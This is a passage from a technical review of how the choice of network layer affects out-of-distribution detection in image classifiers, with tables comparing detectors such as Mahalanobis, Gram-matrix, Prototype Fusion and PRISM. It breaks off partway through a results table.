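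The number of votes $k$ was chosen using a validation set of 500 real outliers, so this version still needs outliers. In a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, performance changed little once $k$ was at least 3, which suggests that a rough guess for $k$ might be enough.

According to the results tables for ES-OOD, stopping early saved 19% to 65% of the computation, depending on the network and training set. The saving reached 99% for plain colours but was at most 17% for LSUN, because detailed scenes are usually flagged only in the last layers. The average FPR95 rose or fell by less than 6 points. The largest single increase was from 1% to 17%, on plain colours with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100.

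These savings almost certainly refer only to outliers. Half of the test images were ID, and most of those have to pass through the whole network, so a 99% saving over all images would be impossible. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, saving 65% of the computation on outliers reduces the total by less than 1%.

### What pseudo-outliers assume

A jigsaw destroys an object's overall shape but preserves its colours, local textures and small parts, such as the wheels and windows of a car. It can therefore stand in for outliers with familiar details in an unfamiliar arrangement. It doesn't resemble a bicycle, which has an intact shape that belongs to no known class, or a house number, which has less detail than a training image. Yu and colleagues chose jigsaws because new objects in familiar-looking pictures are the hardest outliers to detect. Places365 fits that description, yet FeatureNorm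 detected it poorly at the selected blocks.

Yu and colleagues also computed NormRatio with other pseudo-outliers on WideResNet-28, which shows how much the substitute can matter:

| Pseudo-outlier | NormRatio at the 4th block | NormRatio at the 11th block |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 2.51 | 2.03 |
| Upside-down image | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 3 by 3 jigsaw | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| 9 by 9 jigsaw | 0.77 | 1.39 |
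| Random noise | 0.47 | 1.25 |

Using blurred images would have led to choosing the fourth block, while using any of the other altered images would have led to the eleventh. Blurring removes the fine detail that early filters respond to but leaves the object recognisable, so it represents a covariate shift. Jigsaws and upside-down images keep most of the detail but scramble or invert the object. With noise, the ratios at the late blocks varied so much between training runs that the selected block might change. Someone who mainly wants to detect out-of-focus photographs would have reason to prefer the fourth block, so even a method without real outliers requires a guess about what the outliers will look like.

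Jigsaws could fail completely on some training sets, because a shuffled image of tissue or farmland may look much like another image of the same class. A large NormRatio would then mostly reflect the cuts between pieces. The papers on NormRatio and EOOD test only classifiers of CIFAR and ImageNet photographs, where shape usually matters.

LA-OOD's use of shifted feature vectors assumes instead that outliers lie outside the training data at the layer being used. If a layer maps an outlier into the middle of the training data, as the penultimate layer of the airplane, cat and truck network did with dogs, no kernel width will make it detectable there. Taking the maximum over layers then helps only if another layer separates the outlier from the training data.

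Mondal and colleagues tested two other substitutes for real outliers when tuning detectors: noise images and adversarial images, which are training images with small changes that increase the classifier's loss. Neither was consistently better across datasets and networks, and results varied considerably with the strength of the noise. Their own method trains several copies of the network, each without a few randomly chosen classes, and tunes the detector to recognise the missing classes. These are real images of unfamiliar objects, so they represent near-OOD inputs better than jigsaws do. The method beat the alternatives for detectors with many parameters but was only about level with them for detectors with few. A layer number is a single parameter, so the benefit for choosing a layer might be small. The best layer of a copy trained on fewer classes also may not be the best layer of the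 original network.

Work on CLIP suggests that real photographs make better substitutes than altered training images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) avoids the question by choosing subsets of CLIP's layers with an entropy criterion that needs no outliers, but De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Equal*, train a small network to choose the layers for each image, which requires examples of outliers. They collected photographs from Wikimedia Commons by searching for terms at least two steps away from every ImageNet class in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They then trained the same small network with different substitutes:

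| Substitute for outliers | Average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|
| Retrieved photographs | 18.9% |
| Best existing outlier dataset | 23.7% |
| Crops of training images | 26.7% |
| Synthetic images made from training data | 27.4% |

Retrieving the photographs required only the names of the known classes. However, De la Jara and colleagues do not claim that the search terms exclude everything in the test sets, so some of the advantage may come from photographs that resemble the test outliers.

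## How the best layer changes with the outliers, the network and the score

Choosing a layer in advance makes sense only if that layer also suits the outliers that turn up later. Abdelzad and colleagues claimed in 2019 that one early layer does, but in most later experiments the best layer depended on the outliers, the network and the score. The last layers were the worst for detecting outliers in some of the networks tested and the best in others.

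### Artefacts, pacemakers and unseen patients

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, computed the Mahalanobis distance after every module of a network. A module is a single operation, such as a convolution, a batch normalisation, a ReLU or the addition at the end of a shortcut connection. They averaged each channel of the module's output over the image, then took the distance to the nearest class of training images.

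In the first experiment, Anthony and Kamnitsas trained a ResNet-18 to tell chest X-rays of an enlarged heart from those of a collapsed lung. They held back a tenth of the scans and made outliers by adding an artefact to each of these at a random position. Grey squares were easiest to detect in earlier layers, and larger squares were easier than smaller ones. The AUROC was poor at the penultimate layer, where most people compute this distance. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth from the square, and the layer weights that worked best for one artefact worsened detection of the other. The scans, network and score were the same for both artefacts, so the change of artefact must have changed the best layer.

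For a more realistic test, they labelled half of the collection's frontal scans by hand, noting pacemakers and other devices. Some networks learned to recognise pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from scans without devices, and the outliers were scans with pacemakers. Other networks learned the same task from men's scans only, and the outliers were women's scans. The numbers are AUROCs:

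| Outliers | Network | Softmax | Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | Mahalanobis, best module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | ResNet-18 | 58.4% | 57.1% | 75.1% |
| Pacemakers | VGG-16 | 58.3% | 55.8% | 76.4% |
| Women's scans | ResNet-18 | 57.0% | 55.6% | 72.2% |
| Women's scans | VGG-16 | 56.6% | 55.2% | 76.3% |

The penultimate layer was only slightly better than chance, and the best module improved on it by 17 to 21 points. Finding the best module required the test outliers, so these gains are upper limits. A simpler remedy that doesn't need outliers also helped. For pacemakers on the ResNet-18, summing the distances from several layers gave an AUROC of 64.5%, and excluding the penultimate layer raised this to 71.4%.

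All of these outliers are covariate shifts, because a patient with a pacemaker still either has an effusion or does not. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about which layer is best for detecting new classes.

### One detector for each part of the network

Since the best depth varied, Anthony and Kamnitsas proposed running several detectors at once. Their multi-branch detector divides the network into parts, or branches, at the points where the feature maps shrink. A ResNet-18 has four. The score of branch $b$ is

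$$S_b(x)=\sum_{\ell\in L_b}\frac{D_\ell(x)-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell},$$

where $L_b$ contains the branch's modules, $D_\ell$ is the Mahalanobis distance after module $\ell$, and $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are its mean and standard deviation on training images. Standardising the distances keeps any one module from dominating the sum.

In the ResNet-18, the fourth and last branch was best for detecting pacemakers, with an AUROC of 76.1%. Averaging the output of its last ReLU gives the penultimate vector, which had an AUROC of only 57.1%. Most of the detectable difference therefore disappeared within this branch, and a detector can avoid the loss without going back to the early layers.

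The third branch was best for women's scans, but by a small margin. With input preprocessing added, its AUROC was 72.1%, compared with 71.4% for the fourth branch, so using the fourth branch for both kinds of outlier would have lowered the AUROC for women's scans by less than a point. In VGG-16, the last branch was best for both kinds. The artificial squares and rings are therefore stronger evidence than the real outliers that the best layer changes with the type of outlier.

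Each of the four detectors needs its own threshold. Anthony and Kamnitsas flagged a scan if any branch exceeded its threshold, and used a grid search to find the thresholds that worked best on pacemakers and women's scans together. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ID scans accepted and the share of outliers caught, was 71.4% for the multi-branch detector and 68.1% for a single weighted sum whose weights were also fitted to outliers. They acknowledge that 71.4% is an upper bound, because the search used the same outliers the detector was meant to catch. How to set the thresholds without outliers remains an open question.

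### New classes and corrupted images

Guglielmo and Masana tested new classes as well as changes in appearance. They computed the energy score after every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and used an oracle to choose the best hidden layer. The chosen layer had an AUROC of 90.25% on near outliers, compared with 87.58% for the logits, and 96.00% on far outliers, compared with 91.21% for the logits.

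The oracle chose both the layer and the direction of the score. At layers where outliers had lower energy, it reversed the score, which turns an AUROC of 20% into 80%. The comparison therefore exaggerates the practical advantage of hidden layers.

The direction may vary because of how the energy is calculated. In a hidden layer, the energy is roughly the negative of the largest activation. For example, if one of 1,000 units has an activation of 10 and the others are at zero, the energy is −10.04. Images with sharper edges or more contrast than the training images may therefore have lower energy, and plainer images may have higher energy. Guglielmo and Masana did not test this explanation.

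Because the oracle has these advantages, its losses are more informative than its wins. The next table gives AUROCs for a ResNet, EfficientNet-B7 and ViT-B/16. The ResNet is a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 otherwise. EfficientNet-B7 is also convolutional but has a different architecture, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Network | Training data | Near-OOD: logits | Near-OOD: best hidden layer | Far-OOD: logits | Far-OOD: best hidden layer |
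|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 90.3% | 91.2% | 96.0% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 80.9% | 71.6% | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| ResNet | ImageNet-200 | 82.5% | 86.7% | 90.9% | 76.1% |
| ResNet | ImageNet-1K | 75.9% | 79.0% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 87.4% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 84.2% | 86.9% | 99.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet-200 | 75.0% | 78.8% | 86.5% | 93.0% |
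| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet-1K | 65.2% | 85.2% | 81.7% | 94.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 79.4% | 93.9% | 96.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 88.8% | 81.4% | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-200 | 69.7% | 62.2% | 83.5% | 81.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 62.9% | 74.1% | 78.7% | 88.4% |

The logits were the best layer in 8 of the 24 comparisons. In those cases, no hidden layer would have improved a detector that used this score, whichever direction it used.

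For the CIFAR networks, the best layer depended largely on the kind of outlier. The best hidden layer won all six comparisons on far outliers, which include digits and textures, but lost five of the six on near outliers, which are new objects in similar photographs. We would expect this if hidden layers mainly respond to low-level differences and the logits to evidence about the class. The pattern did not hold for ImageNet-1K, where the hidden layer also won on near outliers in all three networks, although "near" for ImageNet means little more than hard for existing detectors.

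The results are clearer for corrupted images. Guglielmo and Masana treated CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption as outliers, and the best hidden layer did better than the logits on every one. The improvement was smallest for glass blur, from 85.8% to 88.5%, and largest for changes in colour saturation, from 57.5% to 91.0%. Early layers often worked well for corruptions, whereas the best layers for new classes tended to be later. How the best layer depends on the kind of shift is therefore well tested, at least for CIFAR-10. The usual explanation is that early layers respond to edges and colours and late ones to objects. This is plausible, but these experiments do not test it directly.

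Corruption can also affect ID images and outliers together, as when fog covers everything a car's camera sees. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the same corruption to CIFAR-100 images and LSUN outliers. Gaussian noise reduced the separation between the two mainly in late layers, and defocus blur reduced it mainly in early ones. A layer that works well in clear conditions may therefore be a poor choice in others, even if the outliers stay the same.

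### Simple and detailed images

Another way to describe outliers is by how much detail they contain. Lin, Dutta Roy and Li (2021), in *MOOD*, measured an image's complexity by the number of bits it takes up after lossless compression, as in a PNG file. They used a network with five exits at increasing depths, each with its own classifier. If $L(x)$ is the image's complexity divided by the highest complexity in the ID data, the detector uses exit

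$$I(x)=\min\bigl(\lceil 5\,L(x)\rceil,\,5\bigr).$$

An image with $L(x)=0.35$ leaves at the second exit, since 1.75 rounds up to 2, and its score is the energy at that exit. Typical energies differ between exits, so Lin and colleagues subtract the average energy of ID images at each exit, which lets them use one threshold for all exits.

In a test of ten outlier sets, ranging from MNIST's digits to shrunken scenes from LSUN, early exits worked best for the simple sets and later exits for the complex ones. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their VGG-16, where a middle layer was best for house numbers and the last layer for scenes.

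Adapting the exit to each image improved detection only slightly. Compared with using the energy at the last exit, it raised the average AUROC from 90.5% to 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.5% to 85.0% on CIFAR-100. The main benefit was speed, because the method reduced computation by 22% on average and by up to 71% on the simplest images.

The link between complexity and depth may not apply fully to ordinary classifiers. Training a classifier at every exit pushes even the early layers to learn features that separate the classes, and this pressure is weaker in the early layers of a standard ResNet. The ten datasets also differ in subject as well as complexity, since the simplest show digits and the most complex show scenes. Artefacts from shrinking the scenes probably make them harder to compress, too. Varying the detail in the same pictures would be a cleaner test.

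Skin images show that complexity isn't the only thing that matters. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, trained networks on eight kinds of skin disease and chose the best layer separately for each of six outlier sets. They used a one-class support vector machine at the earlier layers and a different score, based on correlations between channels, at the penultimate layer. These are the layers they chose for four of the sets, counted from the input:

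| Network | ImageNet photographs | Bowel tissue | Disease-free crops | Healthy skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 25 | 39 | 3 | 74 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 18 | 25 | 2 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| VGG-16 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 13 |

The last two sets both show skin without disease, but the best layers for detecting them are far apart in the network. The crops come from the same collection as the training images, while the pictures of healthy skin come from social networks. Enlarging a crop may blur it in a way that the first layers respond to, but this is a guess.

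Huang and colleagues used the test outliers to choose each layer, yet their detector caught on average only 2 to 6 percentage points more outliers than the penultimate-layer score alone at the same rate of accepted ID images. The choice of layer matters less when the outliers are easy to detect. For bowel tissue and for skin images with a box over most of the lesion, for example, performance was fairly stable across layers and fell only in the deepest ones.

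### The network and its training data

Changing the training classes can change the result even with the same architecture. In Guglielmo and Masana's ResNet-18, the best hidden layer was almost 3 points better than the logits on near outliers when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, but more than 9 points worse when it was trained on CIFAR-100. Changing the architecture can have a similar effect. With CIFAR-10 training data, the best hidden layer was 10 points worse than the logits in EfficientNet-B7 and 12 points worse in the vision transformer. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the networks differ in size and the oracle could choose only among the transformer's fully connected layers.

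Pretrained models show the same dependence. *Mysteries of the Deep* reports that the best combinations of layers differ considerably between ID datasets. De la Jara and colleagues found that the best layers of CLIP depend on both the outliers and the architecture.

Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, compared ten layers in each of two networks for satellite images. One was a ResNet-50 that classifies land use in the EuroSAT images, and the other was a segmentation network that marks buildings in xBD, a collection of images taken before and after disasters. For EuroSAT, they left out each of the ten classes in turn and used it as the outlier. They also trained a network on western Europe and tested it on eastern Europe. For xBD, the outliers came from a different disaster, place or time.

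| Layer | EuroSAT: average FPR95 | xBD: average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 30% | 46% |
| Best of the ten layers | 6% (139th of 217) | 32% (60th of 223) |
| Last convolutional layer | 18% | 81% |

A middle layer was best for EuroSAT, where most outliers were new classes, and a fairly early layer was best for xBD, where the outliers were covariate shifts. These results fit the distinction between semantic and low-level differences, but the two networks also have different tasks. The segmentation network's last layers produce a map of buildings and may discard information that a classifier's last layers would keep.

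Even within xBD, the best layer varied widely. For a network trained on images of Hurricane Matthew, the first layer was best for detecting images of an earthquake in Mexico, with an FPR95 of 11%, while the last layer had 97%. For a network trained on floods in Nepal, the first layer failed completely on floods in the American Midwest, while the 60th had an FPR95 of 9%. The reported fractions suggest that each xBD result is based on only 34 to 73 images, so small differences between layers mean little. Ekim and colleagues also trained the detector on labelled outliers, so the comparison shows at which layers a detector can learn to tell those outliers from ID images. A detector fitted only to ID images might work best at another layer.

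The variety of the training images may also affect which layer is best, though this is still conjecture. A network trained to separate a thousand varied classes may retain more features in its last layers than one trained only to detect fluid in chest X-rays. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, give some indirect support. They found that networks trained on patient records from several hospitals were less overconfident on outliers than networks trained on records from one hospital, and saw a similar difference between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. But they did not compare layers, and the datasets differ in other ways. The EfficientNet-B7 trained on ImageNet-1K also fits this idea poorly, because its best hidden layer was 20 points better than its logits on near outliers despite the thousand varied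 classes.

### When the last stage is best

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, came to the opposite conclusion from Anthony and Kamnitsas. Their detector multiplies an existing score, such as the energy, by a factor

$$\gamma(x)=\sum_k \min\bigl(s_k(x),\,c\bigr),$$

where $s_k$ is the mean, standard deviation or maximum of channel $k$, and $c$ limits the influence of unusually large values. To decide where to compute the factor, they calculated it from the channel means after each of the four stages of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. (A stage is what the ResNet-18 example called a block.) In the first three stages, the values for ImageNet and for outliers overlapped heavily. The fourth separated them best, for textures, scenes and iNaturalist's plants alike.

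Hassan and colleagues explain this by the features that each stage learns. They argue that edges, textures and patches of colour occur in all natural images, while the last stage responds to complex structures specific to the known classes. This explanation fits photographs of scenes and plants better than it fits pictures of textures, which should differ from ordinary photographs in their low-level features too.

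The score may be a large part of the reason. Summing the channels removes information about which ones responded. If ID images have channel means near $(3,1)$ and outliers have means near $(1,3)$, both sums are about 4, but the Mahalanobis distance separates the groups easily. Early stages could therefore contain a clear difference that the factor misses. Yu and colleagues' FeatureNorm also measures overall activation strength. Their selection method chose the 15th of 16 blocks in an ImageNet ResNet-50, which agrees with Hassan and colleagues' result.

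Computing the Mahalanobis distance at the same four stages would test this explanation. Hassan and colleagues left that distance out of their main comparisons because of its computational demands and limited performance. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the disagreement with the X-ray results comes from the score and how much from the images. Their experiment supports using the last stage for detectors that measure total activation, but it does not show that early stages are uninformative.

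### Where in a block to read the feature

Two detectors can use the same block but take features from different layers within it. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that the AUROC was generally higher after a ReLU than after the convolution and batch normalisation just before it. This may be because each channel is averaged. In a trained network, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. The channel's average changes in the same way, and refitting the Mahalanobis distance cancels both changes. Apart from effects at the image borders, the channel averages after a convolution are weighted sums of those before it, so convolution adds no new information to the averages either.

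Applying a ReLU before averaging a channel can preserve a difference that the average would otherwise hide. A channel with the values 3, −1, −1, −1 has an average of 0, the same as a channel that is zero everywhere. After the ReLU, the first average is 0.75 and the second is still 0. This could make a small object such as a pacemaker, which changes a channel in only one place, visible in the averages. Anthony and Kamnitsas did not test this mechanism, but they found that their multi-branch detector usually improved when it used only the modules after ReLUs.

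How a detector summarises each channel also matters. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Hassan and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 24.9% with channel means in their factor, 17.7% with standard deviations and 16.6% with maxima. The advantage of the maximum did not carry over to an ImageNet ResNet-50, where the three versions were within 1.5 points of one another.

Ekim and colleagues also compared averages with maxima. The maximum gave a lower FPR95 in 8 of the 11 EuroSAT tests, but the average was far better in three of the four xBD tests they report. For the network trained on floods in Nepal, FPR95 was 0% with averages and 95% with maxima. They chose maxima for their method because maxima did better in most of the tests overall. A poor result at one layer may therefore be due to the choice between average and maximum rather than to the layer.

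In vision transformers, each block contains a self-attention step, which exchanges information between image patches, and a feedforward network, which processes each patch separately. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from both parts. Activations inside the feedforward network worked best when the new images differed greatly from the pretraining data, while the normalised output of self-attention was better when the difference was small. The probes classified images and did not detect outliers, so it remains untested whether the same choice would suit a detector.

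### Using all the energies, or training every layer

Guglielmo and Masana tried two ways of avoiding the choice of a layer. The first collects the energies of all layers into a vector, with one number per layer, and applies a standard detector to it. They tried the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input and should reconstruct outliers less accurately. These are the AUROCs for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

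| Outliers | Logits only | All layers, Mahalanobis | All layers, nearest neighbours | All layers, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 66.0% | 83.7% | 80.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.8% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 83.1% |
| MNIST | 94.3% | 99.1% | 92.8% | 89.3% |
| SVHN | 91.8% | 94.3% | 89.6% | 88.3% |
| Textures | 89.5% | 93.3% | 87.5% | 84.1% |
| Places365 | 89.3% | 63.7% | 86.0% | 83.3% |

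None of the three did better than the logits on average. The Mahalanobis version was better on digits, house numbers and textures but more than 20 points worse on scenes and on near outliers, another sign that hidden energies mostly reflect low-level properties. (The paper's text credits nearest neighbours with the improvements on the three simpler sets, but in its results table they belong to the Mahalanobis distance.)

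The second approach changes the training so that every convolutional layer separates ID images from outliers. It adds a penalty at each layer when an ID image has an energy above −25 or a sample outlier has an energy below −7. The sample outliers came from ImageNet, so Guglielmo and Masana tested only on far outliers and left out Tiny ImageNet. They retrained the ordinary networks for this comparison, which is why the first two columns differ from the earlier results:

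| Training data | AUROC: logits | AUROC: best hidden layer | AUROC: with the penalty | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 98.5% | 82.3% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.9% | 87.0% | 94.1% | 54.8% | 50.1% |

Detection improved considerably, but classification accuracy fell by more than 4 points. The ordinary networks were already weak classifiers (the CIFAR-10 ResNet-44 that Abdelzad and colleagues used was 92% accurate), so the drop may be different for a well-trained network.

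The penalty was less reliable on corrupted images. Compared with the ordinary network's logits, it raised the AUROC from 80.0% to 99.7% for pixelated images, but lowered it from 73.3% to 61.5% for JPEG compression and from 79.4% to 66.1% for zoom blur. Training every layer on sample outliers makes the choice of layer matter less, but the detector then depends on how well those samples represent the outliers it will have to detect.

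## Combining several layers

If no single layer suits every outlier, a detector can read several. Papers do this in four main ways:

- **Weighted scores:** compute a score at each layer and add the scores up, with equal or fitted weights.
- **Joined features:** place the layers' feature vectors end to end and fit one detector to the long vector. Guglielmo and Masana's vector of energies is a small version, with one number per layer.
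- **Selected subsets:** average the scores of a few layers and ignore the rest.
- **A choice per input:** use different layers for different images, as LA-OOD does when it takes the highest of its one-class support vector machines' scores.

Some detectors combine summed scores with separate thresholds. Anthony and Kamnitsas's multi-branch detector, for example, adds scores within each part of the network but keeps a separate threshold for each part.

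### When averaging helps

Suppose that each layer's score has a standard deviation of 1 for both in-distribution (ID) images and outliers, and that the layers' random errors are independent. If the ID mean at layer $\ell$ is higher by $d_\ell$, the plain average over $n$ layers has an AUROC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_\ell d_\ell}{\sqrt{2n}}\right).$$

| Layers averaged | Values of $d_\ell$ | AUROC |
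|---|---|---|
| One strong layer | 2 | 92.1% |
| Strong layer and one uninformative layer | 2, 0 | 84.1% |
| Strong layer and three uninformative layers | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 76.0% |
| Strong layer and one weaker layer | 2, 1 | 93.3% |
| Two strong layers | 2, 2 | 97.7% |

An uninformative layer adds only noise, so including it lowers the AUROC. A second layer helps only if its $d$ is more than about 41% of the first layer's. Two strong layers together do much better than one because their errors partly cancel. If they made exactly the same errors, the AUROC would stay at 92.1%.

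Weights proportional to $d_\ell$ give the best result and are zero for uninformative layers. But $d_\ell$ depends on the outliers, so a user who has none cannot calculate these weights.

### Fitting the weights

Lee and colleagues' 2018 Mahalanobis detector is the best-known early combination. It computes the Mahalanobis score $S_\ell(x)$ at several layers and adds them up,

$$S(x)=\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\,S_\ell(x).$$

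A logistic regression finds the weights $\alpha_\ell$ that best separate a set of ID images from a set of outliers. When real outliers are unavailable, Lee and colleagues use adversarial images.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, tested how much the choice of samples matters. They fitted weights for the four blocks of a ResNet on one outlier set at a time, then measured the average FPR95 over all the outlier sets for the same task. With images of tumour cells, the weights favoured early blocks for some outlier sets. They favoured intermediate blocks with surgical video frames and later blocks with ImageNet. Even SSB-hard and NINCO, both near-OOD sets for ImageNet, led to different weights. The averages include the outliers used for fitting, so performance on new outliers could be worse.

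### Gram matrices

Sastry and Oore proposed a combination in 2020 that needs no outliers. It describes each layer by its Gram matrix. If $F_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$, the entries are

$$G_{ij}=\sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p).$$

Each entry of a layer's Gram matrix multiplies the values of two channels at each position and sums the products. The entry is large when both channels respond strongly at the same positions, which can't be seen from channel averages. For example, if one channel has the values 1, 0, 1, 0, the entry is 2 when the second channel also has 1, 0, 1, 0, and 0 when the second channel has 0, 1, 0, 1, although the second channel's average is 0.5 in both cases. The detector records the range of each entry over the training images of each class. For a new image, it adds up, over all layers, how far the entries fall outside the ranges for the predicted class.

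A method that combines layers without using outliers can still be unreliable. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, summarised in the table further down, the Gram detector had the highest average AUROC of 23 detectors (97.6%) on industrial inspection images, but its AUROC on the surgical video was 36.5%, well below chance.

### Equal weights

Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, avoid fitting weights by giving every layer the same one. They average each channel in the last three stages of a convolutional network, scale the resulting vectors to unit length, and compute a mean vector, or prototype, for each class at each stage. At layer $\ell$, an image with features $z_\ell$ gets the score

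$$m_\ell(x)=\max_c\,\cos\bigl(z_\ell(x),\,p_{\ell,c}\bigr),$$

where $p_{\ell,c}$ is the prototype of class $c$. The final score is the average of $m_\ell$ over the three stages. Gul and colleagues also tried giving the most weight to the earliest, middle or last stage, but equal weights did best on all three training sets. Between 5% and 10% of the training images were enough to compute good prototypes.

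The method helped much more with far outliers than with near ones. These are AUROCs:

| Network | Training data | Outliers | Softmax | Prototype Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.8% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.6% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 74.5% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 72.9% | 95.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.8% | 88.3% |
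| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.5% | 98.7% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.7% | 67.6% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.8% | 96.3% |

Some of the paper's summary figures need correcting. It reports an average AUROC of 88.9% for the DenseNet-100 trained on CIFAR-100, but the last two rows average 82.0%. It also reports that Prototype Fusion has the best average on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, but LaREx, a detector that estimates the density of hidden features, has a higher AUROC (89.0% vs. 87.0%). Prototype Fusion did have the lower FPR95 (43.0% vs. 45.6%).

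The ImageNet baselines are also weak. ReAct had an AUROC of 26.6% on this ResNet-50, compared with 93.0% in the paper that introduced it. A different training recipe for the same architecture may be the cause. Krumpl and colleagues found that the energy score, on which ReAct builds, reached only 41.7% with one newer set of ResNet-50 weights.

Layers with equal weights can also differ in how much they influence the average. If the similarities at one layer hardly vary between images, including them hardly changes the ranking. The uninformative layers in the worked example did so much damage because their scores varied as widely as the strong layer's.

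### Sparse autoencoders on several layers

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also average cosine similarities with equal weights, but they first re-encode each layer's features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active units chosen out of many. They trained one autoencoder on each of four layers of the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Each autoencoder had 2,048 units, of which at most 128 or 384 could be active at once, depending on the layer. Each unit tends to respond to something recognisable, such as white and brown dogs or vivid yellow and orange colours.

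If $e_\ell(x)$ is the vector of unit activations at layer $\ell$ and $\mu_{\hat c,\ell}$ its average over training images of the predicted class $\hat c$, the score is

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\cos\bigl(e_\ell(x),\,\mu_{\hat c,\ell}\bigr).$$

With ImageNet-1K as ID, the average AUROC over eight sets of new classes was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. Most of the improvement came from images that look very different from ImageNet photographs. The AUROC rose from 89.3% to 95.3% on Textures and from 93.8% to 98.6% on MNIST's digits, but only from 71.3% to 72.6% on SSB-hard and from 86.4% to 87.3% on NINCO. With a ResNet-50, the average was almost the same as ViM's (89.6% vs. 89.3%), and the largest logit was better at detecting SSB-hard (72.5% vs. 64.3%).

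The best single layer again depended on the outliers. The last layer worked best for NINCO, and an earlier one for Textures and artificially corrupted ImageNet images. Using all four layers detected every outlier set better than using the last layer alone. Nearest neighbours on the ordinary features gained even more from the extra layers, although its final results were worse, so the benefit of extra layers does not depend on the sparse representation. Relative Mahalanobis sometimes got worse when Karmacharya and colleagues added layers.

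The units can also help explain a detection. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each unit from the training images that activated it most, then judge whether the labels of the most active units fitted new images. The labels fitted ID images more often than outliers, and the gap was larger in later layers. A bad fit does not show where the problem began, because a late layer can inherit a difference from an earlier one.

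### One model of the joined features

A sum of scores can miss an unusual combination of features from different layers. Suppose two layers each provide one number with a standard deviation of 1, and the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9 on ID images. An image with values 2 and −2 is only moderately unusual at each layer, and the two squared distances add up to 8. A Mahalanobis distance fitted to both numbers together has a squared value of 80 for this image, because the numbers almost never differ so much on ID images. The same squared distance is only about 4.2 for an image with values 2 and 2.

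Krumpl and colleagues' own detector, PRISM, uses such a joint model. It averages the channels of each chosen layer, scales each layer's vector to unit length so that no layer dominates through its size, and joins the vectors into one vector $z$. For a ResNet-50, the four stages give $256+512+1{,}024+2{,}048=3{,}840$ numbers. A principal component analysis of the training images then keeps the 512 directions of greatest variance. If the columns of $W$ are these directions and $\mu$ is the mean of $z$, the detector computes

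$$u=W^\top(z-\mu),\qquad r=(z-\mu)-Wu,$$

and the score is

$$S(x)=-\Bigl[\min_c\,(u-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu_c)\Bigr]\;\lVert r\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma$ are the class means and shared covariance of $u$. The first factor measures how far the image lies from the nearest class within the 512 directions. The second is the squared length of the residual outside them. Multiplying the factors avoids a balancing constant, since doubling either one for every image leaves the ranking unchanged. The disadvantage is that a very small residual can hide a large distance.

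Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with 22 other post-hoc detectors on photographs, three medical tasks and four industrial ones. They used the same settings for PRISM throughout. The table gives average AUROCs for some of the detectors:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0% | 78.6% | 77.9% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
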